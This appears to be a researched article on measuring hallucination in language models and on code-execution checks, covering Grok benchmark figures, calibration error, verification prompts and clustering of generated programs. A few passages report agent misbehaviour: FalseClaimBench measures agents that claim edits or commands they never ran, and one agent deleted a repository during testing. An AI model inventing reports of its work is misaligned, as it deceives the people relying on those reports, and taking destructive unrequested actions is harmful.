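Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, 4 partially right and 36 wrong, and declines the other 20. Its hallucination rate is the 36 wrong answers divided by the 60 questions it didn't get fully right, or 60 percent. If it had declined 30 of the questions it got wrong, the rate would be 6/60, or 10 percent, although it would still get only 40 right. If it had declined all 100, the rate would be zero. A second model that gets 90 questions right and 8 wrong and declines 2 has a rate of 8/10, or 80 percent, even though only 8 of its 98 answers are wrong.

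Models get no tools or reference material in this test, so it can't show any benefit from code execution. It is meant to measure models' recall and whether their answers reflect the limits of that recall.

Jackson and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 64 percent for Grok 4, compared with xAI's figure of 4.22 percent. Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 for the most correct answers of any model tested, at 39 percent, and GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, a relative of the model with the 4.22 percent figure, reached 72 percent on the same measure, according to Voronoi. Difficult questions and the lack of web search help explain why these rates are so much higher than xAI's, as does calculating them only over the questions a model did not answer correctly.

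Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave Grok 4.20 a hallucination rate of 22 percent in the spring of 2026 and a revised version 17 percent, the lowest of any model at the time. Build Fast with AI restates the first result as a 78 percent "non-hallucination rate" and presents it as evidence that the agents' peer review works. But the leaderboard labels both versions "Reasoning," a separate variant from the multi-agent one. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* lists the two as different products, and gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta* notes that Artificial Analysis had not yet tested the multi-agent variant. Verdent adds that xAI claims 83 percent in internal testing. That may be another mix-up, since the revised version's 17 percent hallucination rate equals an 83 percent non-hallucination rate.

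The improvement from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 had a drawback that the hallucination rate does not show. When Grok 4.3 came out in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it answered 8 percentage points more of the questions correctly than the revised Grok 4.20 but had a hallucination rate 8 points higher. *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives Grok 4.3's accuracy as 35 percent, so the revised Grok 4.20 must have scored about 27 percent. Multiplying each model's hallucination rate by the share of questions it did not get right gives the share of all questions it answered wrongly.

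| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | Partially right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Grok 4.20, revised | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% |

The revised Grok 4.20 gave about 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, but also about 12 fewer right ones, mainly because it declined to answer more often. Declining helps anyone who would act on a wrong answer, but it doesn't find and correct the mistake, as people hope a code check will.

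Training may explain the change. In the Grok 4.20 system card, xAI lists overconfidence among the harmful tendencies it assesses and says it penalized such tendencies during training. A model trained this way would probably decline to answer more often, with or without tools.

Grok 4.5 reversed much of this. Its hallucination rate was 54 percent, more than double its predecessor's 25 percent, while its accuracy rose from 35 to 52 percent. Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor, and Artificial Analysis regards it as a common pattern that larger models have more knowledge and also more confidence in it. Compared with Grok 4 on this benchmark, Grok 4.5 gave 13 more right answers and 13 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. The hallucination rates alone, 64 percent for Grok 4 and 54 percent for Grok 4.5, don't show most of that improvement.

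The figures for newer models are not comparable with the earlier ones. In its August announcement on Grok 4.6, Artificial Analysis (2026) concentrated on office work, coding and cost, and gave no hallucination rate. In October, the company introduced *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. The new version has 3,000 questions and still allows no tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The three lowest hallucination rates on it belong to Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Command A+ at 14 percent, so Grok no longer holds the record it held in the spring.

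### Calibration with one agent and with several

The closest published comparison between one Grok agent and several is in the Grok 4.20 system card, and it measures how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. xAI gave the models questions from Humanity's Last Exam and asked for a confidence score between 0 and 100 percent with each answer. Ideally, a model is right on 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence.

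To measure how far a model falls short of this, xAI sorts the answers into ten bins by confidence, from 0–10 percent up to 90–100 percent. For each bin, it compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. It then combines the ten gaps into one number, the root-mean-square calibration error. In its usual form, this is

√( Σ (nₖ / N) × (cₖ − aₖ)² ),

where nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, cₖ is the average confidence in the bin and aₖ is its accuracy. A model with perfect calibration scores 0.

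For example, a model might give 60 answers at 95 percent confidence, of which 30 are right, and 40 answers at 55 percent confidence, of which 18 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.45 and 0.10. Squaring the gaps, weighting them by each group's share of the answers (0.6 and 0.4) and adding them gives 0.1255, whose square root is about 0.35. Squaring makes the large gap count for more than it would in a weighted average of the gaps, which is 0.31.

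| System | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.58 |
| Grok 4.20, one agent | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.20, several agents | 0.26 |

Grok 4's calibration error was very large. A model would score 0.58 if it were right on 25 percent of the questions and claimed 83 percent confidence on every one. Grok 4.20 with one agent had a much smaller error, but adding agents raised it by 0.07, or more than a third. If the agents' discussion reliably exposed false claims, adding agents would probably reduce overconfidence, or at least not increase it.

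xAI doesn't explain the increase. Agents that are copies of one model tend to make some of the same mistakes, so their agreement may raise the stated confidence more than it raises accuracy. This is only a guess, and the card contains neither a margin of error nor the accuracy of either mode on these questions. The multi-agent mode may have answered more of them correctly and still overstated its confidence by more.

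The calibration error is also a poor substitute for a hallucination rate. A model that is right on 20 percent of its answers and always states 20 percent confidence has an error of zero, although four out of five answers are wrong. The low stated confidence does warn the user. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always states 60 percent confidence has an error of 0.35. Because the gap between confidence and accuracy is squared, the error alone does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. xAI lists the result under "Overconfidence," which is reasonable because leading models get many of these questions wrong.

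The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of running code. xAI evaluated both modes with access to its internal tools, so the main difference between them was the number of agents. In the card, xAI does not specify how often either mode ran a program during this test. The improvement from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20 was much larger, but Grok 4.20 is a different model with different training, so any effect of tools is mixed in with those changes.

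The card also reports how often false suggestions from the user changed the model's answer. In one test, the user asks which other element sodium bicarbonate contains and wrongly suggests that it might be nitrogen. Such suggestions changed 7 percent of Grok 4's answers, 4 percent of Grok 4.20's with one agent and 3 percent with several. The extra agents may have helped slightly, but a difference of one percentage point falls far short of the 65 percent reduction in the popular accounts.

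### The company's internal factuality test

The lowest hallucination rates for Grok come from its developer. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a rate of 0.98 percent for single responses to information-seeking questions. A separate grader checks for unsupported statements against either retrieved material or facts already known to be true. On the same test, the rate was 1.14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 3.35 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

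A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 1.7 percent for the new model. This was an increase of about 70 percent, in a release that SpaceXAI promoted partly for its growing tendency to test its own work. Accuracy on DeepSearchQA, a test of questions that require several searches, also fell slightly, from 85.3 to 81.6 percent. The model did improve at working with code, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, rose from 15.7 to 26.0 percent.

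The increase could be partly due to chance. How likely that is depends on how many questions SpaceXAI used, which it does not state. If each rate is the share of responses with an unsupported claim, 1,000 responses from each model would include about 10 with such a claim for Grok 4.5 and 17 for Grok 4.6, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 responses from each, the counts would be about 98 and 170, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. It is also not entirely clear from the cards whether the rate counts responses or individual claims, so it cannot be compared with the 4.22 percent for Grok 4.1.

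The gap with AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test, is much larger. Grok 4.5 scored 0.98 percent on SpaceXAI's test and 54 percent on AA-Omniscience. Even as a share of all questions, its wrong answers on AA-Omniscience came to about 26 percent. SpaceXAI's result comes from a section of the card about answering with search tools, while AA-Omniscience doesn't provide those tools and uses questions chosen to be hard. Search probably explains part of the difference, but the two scores aren't enough to work out how much.

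This may be the only published hallucination test in which Grok could run code. SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 through Grok Build, its command-line coding agent, which normally gives the model tools. But the card does not show whether the model ran any programs while answering, and it includes no results with code execution turned off. The 1.7 percent figure also predates Grok 4.7.

FalseClaimBench, another internal test in the Grok 4.5 card, is more closely related to code. It examines whether an agent reports edits, fixes or commands that it never carried out. SpaceXAI checks the agent's account against an independent source, the final state of its files. Higher scores mean fewer invented reports. Grok 4.5 scored 84 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 65 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59 percent. The score is an average reward, so 84 percent does not necessarily mean that 16 percent of the reports were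 false.

A model with a high score is less likely to invent test results, but it can still honestly report a test of the wrong condition, as in the flagstone example. The Grok 4.6 card does not include this benchmark, so readers cannot tell from it whether the newer model, which tends to test more, also reports more honestly.

### The missing comparison

None of these figures comes from testing the same Grok model on the same questions with the code tool on and off. Such a test would have to hold everything else constant, including web search, the instructions, the number of agents and the amount of reasoning allowed. Outside researchers could run it as well as SpaceXAI could, because developers choose which tools to give current Grok models through the API.

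The scoring would need to count wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose that without code a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong, and declines 50. With code, it still gets 700 right, but gets 150 wrong and declines 150. An exam score like those in xAI's launch post would show no benefit, even though false answers fell by 40 percent. Researchers would also need to compare the results on each question with and without code, because gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others.

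The choice of questions matters just as much. A fair test would report results separately for questions that a program can settle and questions that it cannot. It would also use the interpreter's logs to identify the answers for which the model ran code.

The test would need about 3,200 questions in each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the hallucination rate from 10 to 8 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance and assuming the two sets of answers are independent. Detecting a drop from 1 to 0.8 percent would take about 35,000. Asking the same questions in both settings reduces these numbers, but a test on which Grok already scores below 2 percent is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a new check.

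Testing the claim about agents would require four settings instead of two: one agent and several agents, each with and without code execution. If using several agents reduced hallucination only when they could run code, that would support the idea that they test one another's answers. If it reduced hallucination equally without code, the benefit would have to come from discussion or the extra attempts.

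Parts of such an experiment already exist. In CritPt v2, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, Artificial Analysis gives models a code execution tool but scores only whether their answers are right. In Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a set of 120 legal tasks, models also have tools, and a model gets no credit for a task if its finished document contains a serious hallucination. Rerunning Harvey LAB-AA without code execution would come close to the missing comparison, although a program can test fewer claims in legal documents than in physics problems.

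Even a full on-off comparison would not separate checking an answer from calculating it in the first place.

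## An experiment that separated checking from calculating

In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated checking from calculating by giving a model the same code tool throughout and changing only the instructions for using it. The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could write and run Python, and the problems came from MATH, a collection of competition problems in seven subjects. The model is long out of date, so its scores don't show what current systems can do, but the design still shows where the benefit of a code tool comes from.

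### Four prompts

One prompt forbade code, another allowed a single program, and a third set no limit, so the model usually ran several short programs. A fourth prompt asked the model to solve the problem with code and then verify its answer with code. If the check returned False, the model was to revise its solution and check again. If the check returned True, or if the model could find no suitable test, it gave its answer.

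| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 60.80% | – |
| One program | 67.58% | 6.78 points |
| Code without limit | 69.69% | 2.11 points |
| Code, then a code check | 73.54% | 3.85 points |

Using code added 12.74 points in total. About 70 percent of that gain came from using code without a prompt asking for a check, and about 30 percent came from adding the check. Assuming the model always gave an answer, the check reduced wrong answers by about 13 percent.

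Zhou and colleagues also report that the unrestricted system scored 27.5 points higher than ordinary GPT-4, which scored 42.20 percent. Running programs can explain only about 9 of those points, because the code version scored 60.80 percent even when the prompt forbade code.

One problem from the study shows that code can correct a model's calculation without correcting its reasoning. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and least common multiple is 126. Their product must be 6 × 126, or 756. Without code, the model chose 21 and 36, which add up to 57, although its own list of factors included a pair with a smaller sum. With one program, it correctly found the pair with the smallest sum, 27 and 28, but it still failed to require a greatest common divisor of 6. Theirs is 1. With unlimited code, the model looked for multiples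 of 6 and reached the right answer, 18 + 42 = 60. Its list still included an invalid pair, 12 and 63, and the answer was right only because that pair has a larger sum.

The experiment did not completely separate calculating from checking. The model sometimes corrected an absurd output without being asked to check it. When asked how long someone would wait for a bus that comes every 20 minutes, it got −311 minutes and then 331 before it changed its method and got the correct answer, 18. Some of the gain from unlimited code is therefore due to informal checking. The verification prompt also told the model to use code "even in every sub-step," so part of the 3.85 points may come from extra calculation.

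A further test suggests that running the check matters more than asking for one. When the model verified its answers in words, it scored 69.29 percent, slightly less than with no check at all. In one case it had to add up 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for every n from 8 to 23. It used a wrong formula and got 302,064. In its check, it wrote that it could not do the sum without a calculator, decided that the method looked correct, and declared the answer true. One line of Python gives the correct total:

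```python
print(sum(4*n**3 + 6*n**2 + 4*n + 1 for n in range(8, 24)))   # 327680
```

### A failed check that led to the right answer

Another problem asks for the smallest positive integer x for which 100,000,000 / x⁴ is less than 1. The model rearranged the inequality, so that x had to be greater than the fourth root of 100,000,000. It computed the root, got exactly 100, and proposed 100 as the answer. Without a check, that was its final answer. With the verification prompt, it put the number back into the original inequality. In simplified form, the two checks it ran were:

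```python
print(100_000_000 / 100**4 < 1)   # 1.0 < 1: False
print(100_000_000 / 101**4 < 1)   # 0.96 < 1: True
```

After the first line returned False, the model recognized that x had to be greater than 100, moved to 101, and checked again.

The arithmetic was right from the start, but the model had confused "greater than" with "at least." The check caught this reasoning error because the expected result came from the question, not from the model's derivation. Together, the two checks prove that 101 is the answer, because the fraction shrinks as x grows. The second check alone would not prove it, since 102 also passes.

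In a random sample of 50 problems, half of the checks were substitutions of this kind. In 22 percent the model solved the problem by a different method, in 18 percent it went over each step again, and in 10 percent it compared the answer with an approximation, such as the sum of the first 10,000 terms of an infinite series.

Zhou and colleagues also examined 100 random problems to see whether the reasoning and the check were sound. In 7, the model had reasoned wrongly and a correct check led it to the right answer. In 12, both were wrong and the error remained. In 5, the reasoning was right but the check failed to confirm it. The sample is small, but it suggests that the check corrected fewer than half of the wrong solutions.

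The benefit also depended on the subject. Accuracy rose by 8.4 points in number theory, where a program can often test a proposed number directly, but by only 0.6 points in geometry. The model had answered 53.4 percent of the geometry problems correctly without a check, so a much larger gain was possible.

### Weighting votes by the check

Zhou and colleagues then had the model attempt each problem 16 times and took the most common answer. Accuracy was 79.88 percent without the check and 83.54 percent with it. Finally, they weighted each attempt by the result of its check. In their example, an attempt counts as 1 vote if the check returned True, 0.5 if it was inconclusive and 0.2 if it returned False.

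The example asks for the 39th decimal digit of 1/19. Six attempts answer 5 and four answer 2, so 5 wins an ordinary vote. Of the six attempts that answer 5, one passed its check, one was inconclusive and four failed, which gives 1 + 0.5 + (4 × 0.2) = 2.3 votes. Of the four that answer 2, three passed and one was inconclusive, which gives 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 votes. The weighted vote therefore selects 2, the correct answer.

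Over the whole benchmark, weighting raised accuracy only from 83.54 to 84.32 percent. The full method scored 14.63 points more than a single unchecked attempt. Voting over repeated attempts accounts for 10.19 of those points, the check for 3.66 and the weighting for 0.78. Someone who saw only the single-attempt and full-method scores could easily credit verification with a gain that came mostly from voting.

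When the check gave a clear result, 95.88 percent of the answers that passed were right, and 79.11 percent of the right answers passed. If about 73.5 percent of all answers with a clear result were right, the formula for confidence after a pass implies a false-pass rate of about 9 percent.

### Training models to use code as they reason

Zhou and colleagues changed only the prompt, but researchers have since trained models to switch between reasoning and running code. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model for mathematics on 38,000 problems. The model could write a program, read its output and continue reasoning. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of whether the program calculated the answer or checked it.

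The trained model solved 42.3 percent of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 31.3 percent for the best similar model that reasoned only in words. Its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the interpreter after training, so it had evidently come to depend on the tool. The drop doesn't show what the model used the tool for.

Code helped considerably in algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very little in geometry, even after training. Bai and colleagues attribute the small gain in geometry to the need to set up the figure correctly at the start. A program can calculate the lengths and angles in the figure the model describes, but the output may not show that the figure is wrong. The weakness may not be permanent, since Grok 4 did well on some of Epoch AI's geometric problems by setting up coordinates.

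Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, found that stronger models checked intermediate results, abandoned failed approaches and worked backward from the goal more often than weaker ones. Because this was only a correlation, they also trained three models on examples of these behaviors. Two improved, one of them by 10.7 percent in the reinforcement learning stage. The third, Qwen3-8B, did worse than with standard training.

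In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to check and repair their own solutions. A small model first attempted a command-line task. A stronger model then tested the solution and repaired any faults, and the small model learned only from this second part. The training raised the success rates of three small models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 9.74 to 16.85 percentage points. Their success rates were also 4.49 to 8.61 points higher than when they learned from the stronger model's complete solutions. Checking and repairing therefore seem to be partly separate skills from solving the task, and models seem to learn them better from their own mistakes than from a stronger model's solutions.

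### Adding and removing the check in 2026

A few experiments from 2026 come closer to varying only whether answers are checked. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) separates checking from calculating most cleanly. It studies models that practice on questions without an answer key by treating their own most common answer as correct, so practice reinforces the mistake when that answer is wrong. The researchers added a second model, the verifier, which turned each solution into a Python program and gave the solution extra votes if the program's output matched its answer. The model solving the problems had no code tool, so code could help only through the check.

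On the 2024 AIME, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 15.8 percent without a verifier, 18.3 percent with a verifier that read the solutions but ran no code, and 20.8 percent when the verifier ran code. The researchers repeated the test 16 times, but the exam has only 30 problems, so each 2.5-point gain represents less than one more problem solved on average. Giving the tool to the solving model instead of the verifier made the results worse. Liao and colleagues think errors in using the tool got mixed up with errors in reasoning.

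They also tried the check without any training, using it only to weight the votes of 16 attempts. Accuracy rose from 19.2 to 20.8 percent on the AIME, from 49.4 to 51.5 percent on the easier AMC, and from 65.0 to 65.5 percent on a selection of MATH problems. The gains are small, and the verifier was right only about 73 percent of the time.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. The verifier translated the characters' statements for a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Practice with ordinary voting lowered accuracy from 52.13 to 48.58 percent, while practice with the solver's checks raised it to 78.50 percent. The conditions in these puzzles are short and explicit, and a solver can test all of them.

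The most extensive comparison for coding agents is *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 ways of adding checks with seven models on tasks from two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. The agents could run code in every setting, including the baseline, so the comparison measures the effect of more checking, not of code execution. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

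| Added check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to check, in the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| Same instruction, in the user's request | +1.2 | −1.1 |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| Further self-checking before finishing | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

In the baseline runs and others that Zhang and colleagues examined, agents ran a recognizable test after only 6.2 to 13.6 percent of their edits, before the next edit or the end of the run. But asking for tests could do damage. Qwen3.7-Max failed one task that it had passed without the instruction, after it deleted a repository to prepare for another test and removed a component it needed. Results for individual models varied widely. Their scores move in steps of a little over one point, which implies fewer than 100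 runs per model and design, so the averages are more reliable.

The separate reviewer started with no memory of the work, ran its own tests and reported its findings, but could not change anything. It was also a different model from the agents, so its fresh start and different weaknesses may both have helped. Heavy's agents are copies of one model, so the result only partly supports Heavy's design.

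Checks also helped in *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules an agent has to discover. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared several kinds of agents, some of which wrote a program to imitate the game. The variant that also replayed events exactly and reported every mismatch ranked first in all four settings. With GPT-5.5 it scored 74.78, against 73.09 for the next best variant. The two variants also differed in other ways, so the check may not account for all of this small gain.

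### Self-correction without outside feedback

The main objection to self-verification is that a model that could recognize its mistake would probably not have made it. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking models to review their answers without any new information. On the GSM8K word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 percent after one round of review and to 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones.

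Huang and colleagues found reasons to doubt the large gains from self-correction that earlier studies had reported. Some of those studies used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was correct. GPT-4 improved to 97.5 percent with that help, but a user who already had the answers would not need the model. Another study left useful instructions out of the first prompt and included them in the review. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions to the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8 percent and review lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

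Letting copies of a model debate did not solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, producing nine responses in total, scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2 percent. This is a reason for caution about Heavy, whose agents also compare their work, although the models in the experiment were much weaker and had no tools.

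The objection is convincing for checks done in words, and the failure of the words-only check in Zhou and colleagues' study is consistent with it. It applies less to code checks, because a program's output gives the model new information. When the model proposed 100 as the solution to the inequality, substituting the number in code returned False, which exposed the error without the model having to detect it first.

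Current agents do correct themselves when they can run code. Luo and colleagues followed ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and graded their first complete solutions and their final ones with the benchmark's own tests, which the agents did not see. The success rate rose by an average of 25.4 points from the first solution to the final one. The agents nearly always checked their work, and when a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65 percent of the time.

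A pass was much less reliable. The checks detected only 61.43 percent of wrong solutions, so they passed nearly 40 percent of them, compared with about 9 percent in the mathematical study. This is probably partly because command-line tasks seldom have a single equation into which an agent can substitute its answer. Only 51.52 percent of the solutions that passed were right, but a pass was still informative, since the figures imply that only about 31 percent of all first solutions were right.

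An interpreter gives a model outside information that is narrow but exact. It can add 16 large numbers, try every case in a finite list, or find that a condition does not hold for a particular value. It also reports when a program cannot run. In Bai and colleagues' study, 39.4 percent of correct responses included at least one program that failed, and the error messages seem to have prompted the model to revise its work. But an interpreter cannot supply a missing fact or detect a program that misrepresents the question, as the one for the flagstones did. In the same study, 36.0 percent of wrong responses contained only programs that ran without error.

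The model also has to act on the result of its check. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a model had to find the angle ABC formed by three points in space. The correct answer is 120 degrees, but the model reversed one of the directions and got 60. It then checked the result with a different formula, and the program returned False. The model's response attributed the mismatch to the direction of the lines, called the first calculation correct, and gave 60 as the answer. Luo and colleagues found that when an agent's check correctly exposed an error, the agent repaired it only 49.36 percent of the time. The rate ranged from about 24 percent for the weakest of the ten agents to 76 percent for the best.

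## Comparing the outputs of several generated programs

A code check needs an expected result, and often nobody has supplied one. Checking only for crashes misses most wrong programs, because they run without trouble. In *CodeTD*, Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) attribute about 78 percent of incorrect programs to logic errors, in which the output is not what the task asked for. Without an expected result, one option is to have a model write many programs for the same task, run them all on the same inputs, and see how many give the same outputs. The size of the largest matching group then serves as a measure of confidence. This measure is good only if programs tend to go wrong in different ways, since programs that make the same mistake can also agree.

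### Grouping programs by behavior

Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) turned this idea into a procedure in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*. The model writes n programs for a task and, in response to separate prompts, m test inputs. A sandbox runs every program on every input and records the outputs. Programs whose outputs match on every input form a group. If the largest group contains at least a fraction τ of the programs, the system returns any program from that group. Otherwise it abstains.

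Comparing outputs doesn't require the model to predict the correct one. This avoids the main weakness of model-written tests, because *Nexus* traced most faulty tests to wrong expected outputs. Programs are grouped by their outputs, so two programs with entirely different code belong together if their outputs match, while a program with "<" in place of "<=" goes into another group once an input exposes the difference.

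For the flagstone problem, for example, a model might write ten programs that take the number of stones and the weight of each, and return the number of 2,000-pound truckloads.

| Programs | 80 stones of 75 lb | 80 stones of 50 lb | 60 stones of 700 lb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 31 |

The six programs in the top row divide the total weight by 2,000. The three below them count whole stones and are right. The last program also counts whole stones but always adds an extra truck, even when the load fits exactly. It answers the original question correctly, so its mistake shows up only on the other inputs. The largest group has six of the ten programs, so the confidence is 0.6. The system abstains if τ is 0.7, but if τ is 0.5 it returns a program that leaves two stones behind.

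Both the inputs and the programs are samples, so chance in either can make the comparison misleading. If two programs give different outputs on a fraction δ of all inputs, the probability that they agree on all m randomly chosen inputs is (1 − δ)ᵐ. When δ is 1 percent, that probability is 0.37 with 100 inputs and 0.05 with 300.

For the programs, Ravuri and Amarasinghe bound the chance that a group looks larger than it should. If the model produces a certain behavior with probability C, the chance that this behavior reaches a higher threshold τ among n programs is at most

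exp(−n [τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))]).

With C = 0.4, τ = 0.6 and 100 programs, the bound is about 0.0003. It applies only to the size of a group and doesn't show whether the group's programs are right. A misreading that appears in 70 percent of a model's programs will pass a threshold of 0.6 almost every time.

### Fewer errors in exchange for fewer answers

Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested the method mainly with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest-style programming problems. Each model wrote 50 programs per task, and GPT-4o wrote all the test inputs. The HumanEval results use only GPT-4o's programs, while the main LiveCodeBench results pool both models' programs. Seven of the 219 LiveCodeBench tasks accept several outputs, so programs can disagree without being wrong. The table covers the other 212. The researchers set the three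 thresholds to allow errors of at most 2, 1 and 0 percent. For those thresholds, the last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program, always answering | 35.1% | 64.9% | 0% |
| Largest group, always answering | 50.9% | 49.1% | 0% |
| Largest group, 2 percent threshold | 36.8% | 1.9% | 61% |
| Largest group, 1 percent threshold | 25.5% | 0.9% | 74% |
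| Largest group, 0 percent threshold | 15.6% | 0% | 84% |

The paper summarizes the result as a cut in the error rate of returned answers from about 65 to 2 percent, which slightly overstates a large reduction. At the 1 percent threshold, the system returned 54 right answers, and even one wrong answer among so few would exceed 1 percent, so the thresholds make sense only as shares of all 212 tasks. At the 2 percent threshold, it gave 78 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 5 percent of its answers were wrong.

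The zero-error result is also based on only 33 answers. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, 33 answers without a mistake would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9 percent. But the researchers chose each threshold on the same tasks they used to report the results, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new tasks.

Abstaining doesn't have to reduce the number of right answers. On HumanEval, GPT-4o answered 84.9 percent of tasks correctly with a single program and 85.2 percent with clustering at the 2 percent threshold, which left roughly 12 percent of tasks unanswered. Choosing the largest group gains some right answers, which can make up for those lost by abstaining.

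Ravuri and Amarasinghe used this to compare models on LiveCodeBench at a fixed number of right answers. When GPT-4.1 wrote one program per task, it was right on 66.5 percent of tasks and wrong on 33.5 percent. With a threshold that kept the right answers at 66.5 percent, clustering lowered the wrong answers to 9.5 percent and left 24 percent of tasks unanswered. For GPT-4o, wrong answers fell from 63.1 to 4.1 percent. This is a better result than Grok 4.20's on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, where a lower hallucination rate came with fewer right answers.

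### Errors that survive the threshold

Four wrong programs passed the 2 percent threshold on HumanEval, and all four errors came from misreading the task. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe added a clarification to each task description, the model solved all four with high confidence.

One of these tasks gives a list of numbers and a list of operations and asks for the value of the expression they form. For 2 + 3 × 4 − 5, the right answer is 9 because multiplication comes before addition. A program that works strictly from left to right returns 15. If most of the programs do this, they form a large group, and confidence in the wrong answer is high. The clarification told the model to respect the order of operations.

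On LiveCodeBench, the researchers inspected every task for which the largest group was wrong. Their figures imply that the programs were too slow in 52 of these tasks, used the wrong algorithm in 17, overlooked a condition in the task in 14, were incomplete in 12 and had a one-line slip in 10. The overlooked conditions produced the most confident errors. When the researchers removed those 14 tasks, the number of tasks they could answer without a mistake rose from 33 to 54. When they instead removed the 17 tasks with a wrong algorithm, it stayed at 33.

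Once the errors from overlooked conditions were gone, the next problem was wrong algorithms. The paper attributes the remaining errors to misinterpretation, which fits its HumanEval results better than these results. A model may understand the question and still write a program that always takes the best immediate step when the task requires planning ahead. The error counts at the three thresholds also seem to leave out slow programs, so part of the apparent drop from 49 percent may come from a change in what counts as an error.

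Even a few examples in the task description can catch some misreadings, because their expected results come from outside the model. The expression task includes the example above with its result, 9, so running a program that evaluates from left to right would expose the mistake. In *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write ten programs per task and discarded those that failed the supplied examples before grouping the rest. This reduced the number of cases where the largest group was mostly wrong from 64 to 35 on the extended HumanEval and from 151 to 78 on LiveCodeBench.

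Cho and colleagues also replaced the fixed test inputs with a solver that searches for an input on which two programs differ. For one task, it found that the list [0, 0, −1] made one program return 0 and another return 1. The solver is less likely to miss a rare difference than fixed inputs are, but it can't separate programs based on the same misreading of the task, because their outputs don't differ.

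### CodeT and model-written tests

Functional clustering simplifies an older method in which the model also wrote the expected outputs. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had a model write both programs and tests with expected outputs, then grouped the programs that passed the same tests. Each group's score was the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they passed. In one case, 30 faulty programs passed 226 tests and 61 correct programs passed 218, but the correct programs scored higher, 13,298 to 6,780, because there were more of them.

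CodeT raised the score of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on HumanEval from 47.0 to 65.8 percent. Its gains have been smaller with newer models, although the conditions differ. When Cho and colleagues applied it to ten programs per task instead of the original 100, average accuracy rose from 75.4 to 79.3 percent on the extended HumanEval and from 56.5 to 61.1 percent on LiveCodeBench. Their own method reached 82.6 and 64.7 percent on the same benchmarks without model-written tests.

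CodeT is based on the assumption that wrong programs rarely agree with one another, which did not always hold for a weaker OpenAI model. In 53 of the 164 HumanEval tasks, that model had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group first, usually because the model had misunderstood the description.

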